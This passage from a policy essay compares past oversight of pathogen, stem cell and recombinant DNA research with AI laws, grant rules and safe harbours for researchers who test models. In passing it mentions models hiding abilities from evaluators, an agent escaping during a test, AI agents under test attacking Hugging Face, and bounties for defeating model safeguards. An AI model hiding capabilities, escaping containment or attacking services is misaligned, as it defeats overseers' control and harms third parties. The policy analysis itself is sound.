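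The public benefit of the rules is just as hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases. None involved a theft, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, but there are no comparable records from before the rules. Investigators concluded that the 2001 spores had come from a federal laboratory, and registration alone does little to stop an insider. Scientists mostly accepted oversight in principle, and in one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

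### The limit on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. His reasons were ethical and unrelated to laboratory safety. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federal projects.

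To do this, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute would have had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. He chose to limit his work in the field instead. The approved lines were also a poor substitute, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect from citations. It counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited each of 16 important early papers on stem cells. Other countries were expanding their research in many fields, which could also lower the American share of citations, so the study compared stem cells with RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, laboratories could not easily switch between them,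 and the new policy applied only to stem cells.

A simplified version of the calculation starts with the growth in American papers relative to foreign ones:

*R* = (*U*after / *U*before) ÷ (*F*after / *F*before),

where *U* and *F* are the numbers of American and foreign papers citing the early work. The estimated effect is *R* for stem cells divided by *R* for RNA interference, minus one. Suppose American stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones tripled, so that *R* was 0.67. If both groups tripled their papers on RNA interference, *R* there was 1, and the estimated American shortfall is 33%. The economists' full model also adjusted for the calendar year, the age of each early paper and how often scientists cited it in general.

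American output was an estimated 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall then shrank to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The recovery was uneven. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33% on average and almost fully recovered after 2003, but elsewhere it fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Leading universities could attract other money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, was founded in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. The number of papers by Americans and foreign colleagues declined only in 2001, while the number with only American authors fell much further. State programmes came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so in December 2005.

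The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased funding by bringing in states, companies and philanthropists. Their money took years to arrive, and scientists outside the leading universities seem to have benefited less from it.

The cause of the initial fall is uncertain. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and a new project usually takes at least six months to produce a paper, so the policy itself can't explain most of that year's drop. The administration had already suspended decisions on grant applications that its predecessor had invited, and Furman and colleagues accept that the resulting uncertainty may have discouraged scientists more than the final rule did. The results also depend on the comparison field. When they used other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, a clear American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and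 2003. That comparison is less reliable because scientists could move between the two kinds of stem cell research.

### Recombinant DNA and the disputed case for self-regulation

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different sources. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to discuss biologists' fears that this research might produce a dangerous microbe. They recommended that scientists continue most of the work, with precautions that matched the likely hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines for the research it funded and issued them on 23 June 1976.

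NIH set a required level of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. The National Cancer Institute explains that physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, one specially designed for potentially epidemic pathogens. Biological containment meant using host organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. University biosafety committees oversaw the work, and a national committee of scientists and lay members advised NIH. At first, NIH prohibited some experiments, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment.

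Revising the guidelines was slow at first. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working time between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled that when NIH settled the first major revision in December 1978, someone sent the health secretary a mock telegram from the Vatican to celebrate.

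Later changes came more easily. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the physical requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. Many scientists working with the strain now had to notify only their local committee instead of sending NIH the details, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). NIH also filled gaps in the guidelines. In 1994 it added containment procedures for plants and large animals after local committees asked for guidance.

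This system plausibly reduced research output less than the select agent rules did, because most scientists did fairly routine experiments and soon faced only a local check. That is an inference from the design of the guidelines, not from a measured comparison of output like those in the studies of anthrax and stem cells. The guidelines must have delayed some research in their first few years. Relaxing them later was easy to justify because the feared hazards remained hypothetical, whereas anthrax had already killed people when Congress tightened the pathogen rules.

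The guidelines that followed Asilomar were tied to government funding, though people often describe the episode as scientists successfully regulating themselves. Scientists did propose the precautions and sit on the committees. Compliance is still mandatory at any institution that takes NIH funding for this kind of research, as UCCS's *Guide to NIH Guidelines* (2018) explains. Companies using their own money had no such duty.

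The biochemist Erwin Chargaff was among those who warned against letting NIH regulate recombinant DNA research. NIH had a conflict of interest because it was the main funder of that research. It did hold a public hearing before issuing its guidelines, and its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) described the decision as the result of extensive scientific and public discussion. The hearing made NIH's decision more open, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest.

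### The features that mattered

The three sets of rules differed in too many ways to show how much each feature contributed. Still, grading by risk looks especially valuable, because it reserves the slowest procedures for the few experiments that may need them. Dias and colleagues published their study before the government divided the select agents into tiers, so it can't settle the question. Someone would have to repeat it with later data to find out whether the tiers made research on the less dangerous agents cheaper.

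A precise scope helps scientists know whether a rule applies to them, but it can still be wrong. The stem cell policy used a clear date, but that date excluded much of the most useful material. The select agent list names its pathogens, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a paper from April 2026, points out that for viruses the list covers only whole genomes, so it misses shorter dangerous sequences that someone might order from a DNA supplier.

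Local review is probably faster because the committee already knows the laboratory, while a federal office has to process applications from the whole country. But a university committee answers to an institution that wants the grant. NIH dealt with this by keeping a role in reviewing the riskiest work, and under the 2002 guidelines the most sensitive experiments still needed approval from both the local committee and NIH's director, after review by the national committee.

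Rules also need a workable way to change. Regulators must review the select agent list at least every two years, and they have removed some agents. But *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the rules, found no published criteria for taking an agent off the list or out of Tier 1. A scientist who suspects an agent is safer than regulators assume therefore can't tell which experiment would persuade them. Experiments couldn't settle whether to change the stem cell limit, because it rested on a moral judgement, and it lasted until President Obama reversed it in 2009.

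### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel is that people working on a defence often need the hazard itself. A vaccine researcher may need live anthrax bacteria, and an alignment researcher may need a model that can hack or one trained to deceive. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the select agent rules could leave society more vulnerable by holding back work on countermeasures. An AI rule that treated a safety experiment like developing a dangerous product could do the same, and some AI laws exempt research partly for that reason.

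Delay could be even more damaging in AI. A wait of six to nine months, like the one at Hensley's laboratory, would use up at least half of a 12-month AI Forge project, and the model might be out of date before the work began. Poorer institutions would probably suffer most again, because a small university group that can't hire compliance staff, as a frontier company can, may choose another subject.

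The comparison is weaker for controlling the hazard. A laboratory can lock a pathogen in a freezer and count the vials. A company can similarly guard the weights of a closed model, but once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and no inventory will be complete. Inventories of naturally occurring pathogens can't be complete either, because a trained microbiologist can isolate some from the environment, but growing and spreading a pathogen takes more work than copying a file.

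NIH could also influence much of the field through funding conditions, because most leading biologists in the 1970s depended on public grants. Frontier AI companies don't need research grants, so grant conditions alone would regulate academics who mostly study existing models and leave out the firms that build the most powerful ones.

Grading AI models by risk would also be harder, because the risk from a laboratory strain of bacteria is fairly stable, while a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or trains it further, and evaluators may not notice an ability that it hides. A review every two years, as for the select agent list, would be too slow for frontier models. NIH could relax its rules as reassuring evidence came in, but after the attack on Hugging Face, AI regulators would have to be at least as ready to tighten theirs.

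Researchers could measure the effects of an AI law much better than they measured the effects of oversight in biology. Dias's team and Furman's team worked from publications and citations years afterwards, so they had little chance of seeing projects that scientists never started. Before a law took effect, NSF could start recording how long researchers wait for access to models, what they spend on compliance and which projects they drop. It would need the same records for similar work the law didn't cover, to avoid mistaking a change in funding for an effect of the law.

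## How AI rules and grant conditions treat fundamental research

Lawmakers can protect much research from the costs of a safety rule by choosing carefully whom the rule covers. AI laws and proposals use three main methods:

- A threshold leaves out models trained with less than a set amount of computing, or developers below a set revenue.
- An exemption leaves out a purpose, such as scientific research, or a kind of institution, such as a university.
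- A safe harbour protects people who test someone else's model in good faith, usually from lawsuits or from losing their accounts.

Scientists who take public money also have to follow the conditions attached to it, which can restrict research that no AI law touches.

### A university trains a model

Suppose a university trains a language model on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and the university achieves 40% of that. The total is

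1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is 3% of 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. The same chips would have to run for almost eight years to reach it. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the university's run costs about $5.4 million and a run at the threshold about $170 million. The largest grant in NSF's safety programme was $1.5 million, so few American academics will need an exemption from these laws soon.

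The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the university's run is about 31% of that. But lighter duties can apply to smaller models, so the university might still rely on the act's research exclusion, which covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate clause excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

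The university could train and study its model under these exclusions. It might lose the exclusions if it released the weights in Europe for anyone to use, because a company could then build a product on the model. Even then, the university might argue that giving the model away wasn't commercial activity.

### What the American texts protect

California's SB 53 has no exemption for research or universities, but it makes it easier for developers to share models with researchers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines "deploy" to exclude giving someone access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore let a university test an unreleased model without publishing the report first. The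 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same exception.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes a little further by also excluding access for "researching" the model. That could help an interpretability team that is studying how a model stores facts rather than evaluating its safety. The final law may differ.

New York's RAISE Act exempts certain institutions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The exemption covers "accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also covers Empire AI, a computing consortium for the state's research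 institutions.

That exemption could matter for a university that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Many large universities take in more than that from tuition, grants and hospitals, so in California such a university could have the same duties as a major AI company. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because a developer counts as "large" only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

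### A non-profit retrains a frontier-scale model

Suppose a non-profit downloads an open-weight model whose developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, and wants to know whether someone could make the model good at hacking. If the non-profit only runs tests, none of the American texts treats it as a developer. But a determined attacker might retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so a realistic test should do the same. The non-profit spends 10²² operations on this fine-tuning, which costs about $17,000 at the same rental price.

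Whether the non-profit has now trained a frontier model depends on the wording of the rules. All four American texts count the original training run together with later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, the retrained model's total is therefore more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations, though the non-profit performed only 0.005% of them.

California's definition of a developer also refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which should exclude the non-profit. The FRONTIER Act and the engrossed Illinois bill don't have that phrase. A court could reasonably decide that only a developer's own computing counts, but a small organisation can't be sure in advance that it would.

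| Rule | Main protection for research | University's model | Non-profit's retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exclusion for scientific research | Outside while used only for research | Outside while used only for research |
| California SB 53 | Evaluation access does not count as deployment | Below the threshold | Probably outside |
| New York RAISE Act | Exemption for academic research at accredited institutions | Below the threshold, and exempt | Unclear, with no academic exemption |
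| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed) | Research and evaluation access does not count as deployment | Below the threshold | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation access does not count as deployment | Below the threshold | Unclear |

The non-profit would be too small for the heaviest duties under any of the American texts. If the FRONTIER Act covered it, the non-profit's main burden would probably be reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whereas California and the engrossed Illinois bill count it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but has no similar exception for loss of control. The non-profit might therefore have to file a report if its agent briefly escaped during a test of whether it could.

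Such a report would take little effort and could be useful, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. The uncertainty about what must be reported is harder to justify, because a missed report could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. Congress could remove that uncertainty by copying California's phrase and stating when an escape during a test counts as an incident.

Illinois's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which plainly includes a research non-profit. This wording also suggests that the law might not cover a state university, even though it covers a private university doing the same work.

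Europe's rule is easier on the non-profit because it depends on purpose, so a university and an independent laboratory get the same treatment. The non-profit would still have some protection if it later released its model. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and the non-profit used far less. But removing a model's safeguards can make it dangerous even when doing so takes little computing, so this threshold could miss a harmful release.

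Exemptions based on purpose also give companies a reason to describe their work as research. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a blanket exemption for testing would have covered one of the most serious incidents so far. It would be safer to exempt researchers from paperwork about products but still require them to contain dangerous experiments and report accidents. The weakness of New York's approach is that it depends on who does the work, so it would protect a university's risky experiment but not the same experiment at an independent non-profit such as Redwood Research or METR.

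An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also interrupt research. Besides the suspended model, it would normally cover modified versions and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. A university studying the model in partnership with the developer might have to stop, but an independent group that had already downloaded the weights probably would not. The Secretary of Commerce could write an exception for safety research but wouldn't have to, even though a suspected catastrophic risk would be a strong reason to study the model.

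### Thresholds that go out of date

A computing threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training begins, but they can't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. The main objection is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, someone who needs *C* operations today will need

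*C* × 2^(−*m*/8)

after *m* months. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 3 × 10²⁴ after about 40 months. The university could then match it with its 90-day run, and the law would still count that run as 3% of the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which puts the date anywhere from about two to six years away. Some improvements may also work best in very large training runs, which would make the gain smaller for a university.

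Compute thresholds can also become too broad as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this could bring more developers under SB 53. By 2030, a 10²⁶ threshold might cover models well behind the frontier and miss smaller ones as dangerous as today's most capable models.

Lawmakers should raise the threshold as the frontier moves if it is meant to identify the most advanced models. If it is meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, they may have to lower it, since a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

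From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature also stated in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

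The FRONTIER Act is less coherent on this point. It would require the under secretary to set thresholds that capture models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but would never allow the under secretary to lower those thresholds. The official could therefore be unable to follow the bill's criteria.

New York's final law also has a gap for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. An earlier version on the New York State Senate website covered some of them, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final definition of a frontier model leaves them out. Distillation can give a small model some dangerous abilities even if its training never approaches 10²⁶ operations.

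Lowering every threshold to 10²⁴ would catch more of these models, but it would also cover the university's training run. Congress could instead apply light duties, such as reporting serious accidents, at the lower level and reserve audits for much larger developers. It could also let evaluators bring a smaller model under the law if they found that it had a specific dangerous ability. This would target risk more accurately, but only if evaluators knew which small models to test.

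### Protection for people who test models

Companies' terms of service often forbid outside researchers who study closed models from trying to bypass safeguards, even to measure how well those safeguards work. The company can suspend the account of a researcher who tries, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour). It would also protect the researchers who did this work from having their accounts suspended (a technical safe harbour).

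The technical commitment is harder to make because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal from their prompts alone. The proposal was to let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or to give suspended researchers reasons and a fair appeal. Neither option would require a company to tolerate real misuse. But approval through universities could exclude independent researchers, who already have trouble getting access.

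Companies have adopted part of this. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of that protection remained unclear. In 2024 Anthropic started an invitation-only programme that paid up to $15,000 for ways to defeat its safeguards across many dangerous requests. The next year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on its biology safeguards, but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

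These bounties help the companies and show that paying outsiders to attack a model is practical. They are a poor substitute for open research, because the company chooses the question and may control what participants publish. Someone studying sycophancy might not qualify for payment or protection. A safe harbour doesn't provide access to a model's weights, so it would help people who test a model's answers much more than people who study its internal computations.

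Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and much alignment research doesn't clearly count as security research. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, but no similar protection to other researchers. It would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but a researcher could still lose their account for the testing that revealed it.

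Congress could add a safe harbour to the bill at almost no cost to taxpayers. The safe harbour could protect researchers who avoid harming real people, respect other people's data and give the company time to fix serious flaws before they publish. An agency could also make these terms a condition of buying a company's model, so the government would not need to regulate every developer.

### Directive 189

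President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. The directive made it government policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The policy does not cover proprietary research or product development.

Under the directive, the government should classify the results of federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control over them. Agencies must consider classification before making an award and review their projects periodically. They may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified work, except as a statute provides. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, shortly after the anthrax letters.

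The directive has no middle category for research that is too risky to publish in full but too useful to classify. Suppose the university wins a federal grant and discovers a cheap way to remove the safeguards from any open model. The agency could classify the discovery, which would exclude most of the university's foreign students and outside reviewers. If it doesn't, the directive leaves the scientists free to publish even details that help attackers, though they can choose to withhold them. Most alignment research doesn't raise this problem.

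The directive's protection has other limits. It is a presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. It applies to federally funded research, so it wouldn't protect the non-profit if its money came from a foundation. It was also written to cover information, and nobody in 1985 had to decide whether a trained model's weights were a research result, a tool or a product.

The directive doesn't restrain companies either. If a company provides access to a closed model in return for the right to approve papers, the university's project may no longer count as fundamental research. A short review to remove trade secrets is usually compatible with open publication, but a veto over embarrassing findings is not. Universities should agree on the review terms before accepting access, because they will have little bargaining power once their results depend on it.

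### The proposed grant rule

A proposed regulation could restrict federally funded science without classifying any of it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, published the proposal with dozens of grant-making agencies on 29 May 2026. The proposal would rewrite the general rules for federal grants and cooperative agreements. The public comment period closed on 13 July, and Ropes & Gray (2026) reported a planned start date of 1 October if OMB finalised the rule. It is unclear whether OMB has finalised it, so the provisions below come from the proposal.

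OMB said it wanted more transparency, accountability and oversight, with less burden on recipients, according to Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) quotes one of OMB's examples of "wasteful spending", the possible use of grants to provide services for illegal immigrants. Elected officials have a legitimate interest in how agencies spend public money. Critics of the proposed rule mostly accept this but object to the powers the rule would give those officials.

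The Federation of American Scientists asked OMB to reconsider the rule. FAS (2026) objected to four provisions that would affect researchers directly:

- **Political review.** Political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and could not simply defer to peer reviewers. The proposal sets no deadline and gives applicants no appeal.
- **Termination.** An agency could end a grant that no longer served its priorities or the national interest, as officials understood them at the time. It would owe the recipient only a brief summary of its reasons, and there would be no appeal from a decision based on priorities.
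- **Foreign collaboration.** The rule would prohibit many international collaborations unless officials approved an exception. It doesn't make clear which affiliates of a foreign institution it covers.
- **Publication costs.** Grants could not pay these costs unless Congress or the agency had expressly approved them in advance.

The termination power would especially harm long projects. As an illustration, if a grant had a 10% chance of cancellation each year, a three-year project would have a 73% chance of finishing and a five-year project 59%, so a researcher might prefer a short, safe project. The Niskanen Center and IFP similarly argued that the rule would weaken the credibility of multi-year commitments and the long-term funding that ambitious research needs.

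OMB could fairly argue that priorities change and agencies shouldn't keep paying for obsolete work, since an alignment project designed for one generation of models can be out of date before it ends. But agencies can already stop projects that fail to make satisfactory progress, and can end awards that no longer meet programme goals if the original terms allow it. A power to stop a successful project because officials dislike its subject is much broader, and it could discourage scientists from publishing results that embarrass the administration or a favoured company.

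FAS proposed narrower versions of these powers in case OMB kept them. A political appointee would have 30 days to review an award, using criteria published before applicants applied. If the appointee missed the deadline without a written extension, the award would go ahead. An agency that wanted to end a grant because its priorities had changed would have to document its reasons, give 90 days' notice and allow an appeal. Officials would still control priorities, but it would be harder for them to use that control arbitrarily.

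The foreign collaboration rule is hard to reconcile with Directive 189, which generally rules out restrictions on unclassified research unless a statute provides for them. A general OMB regulation is not itself a statute. The conflict might not block the rule, though, because OMB might rely on its statutory authority over grants, and the directive probably gives a university no right to sue. The rule could deter an American university from doing alignment research with the UK's AISI or Canada's LawZero.

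FAS preferred the government's existing system, in which researchers disclose their foreign ties. If OMB insisted on excluding certain institutions, FAS suggested using a test from the CHIPS and Science Act programme, which would bar, for example, an institution in which a government of concern such as China's held at least 25% of the votes, board seats or equity. Universities could check this themselves, though it would still be a poor measure of a particular project's risk.

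FAS estimated that the publication provision would affect $125 million to $185 million a year in costs on NSF research awards alone. That averages about $15,000 to $22,000 for each of the roughly 8,300 awards NSF makes a year. Alignment research might be affected less than biology because much AI research appears in free online preprints. FAS also pointed out that its estimate exceeds the $100 million level at which an executive order requires a full cost-benefit analysis. OMB had classified the rule as below that level.

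One part of NSF's own draft guidance disallowed publication costs, while others allowed them or required researchers to publish promptly. The proposal was also unclear about whether the new terms would apply to existing grants when agencies released the next year's money. A scientist in the third year of a five-year project might have to accept conditions that didn't exist when the university hired the staff.

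FAS agreed that peer review had become slow and too cautious, and it wanted grantees to report experiments that found nothing. Such reports would be particularly useful in alignment, where reading about a failed attempt to detect deception could save another team months of work. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, also supported clearer grant rules and less paperwork. But AAU (2026) argued that many of OMB's changes went far beyond grant management and would expand the executive branch's discretion.
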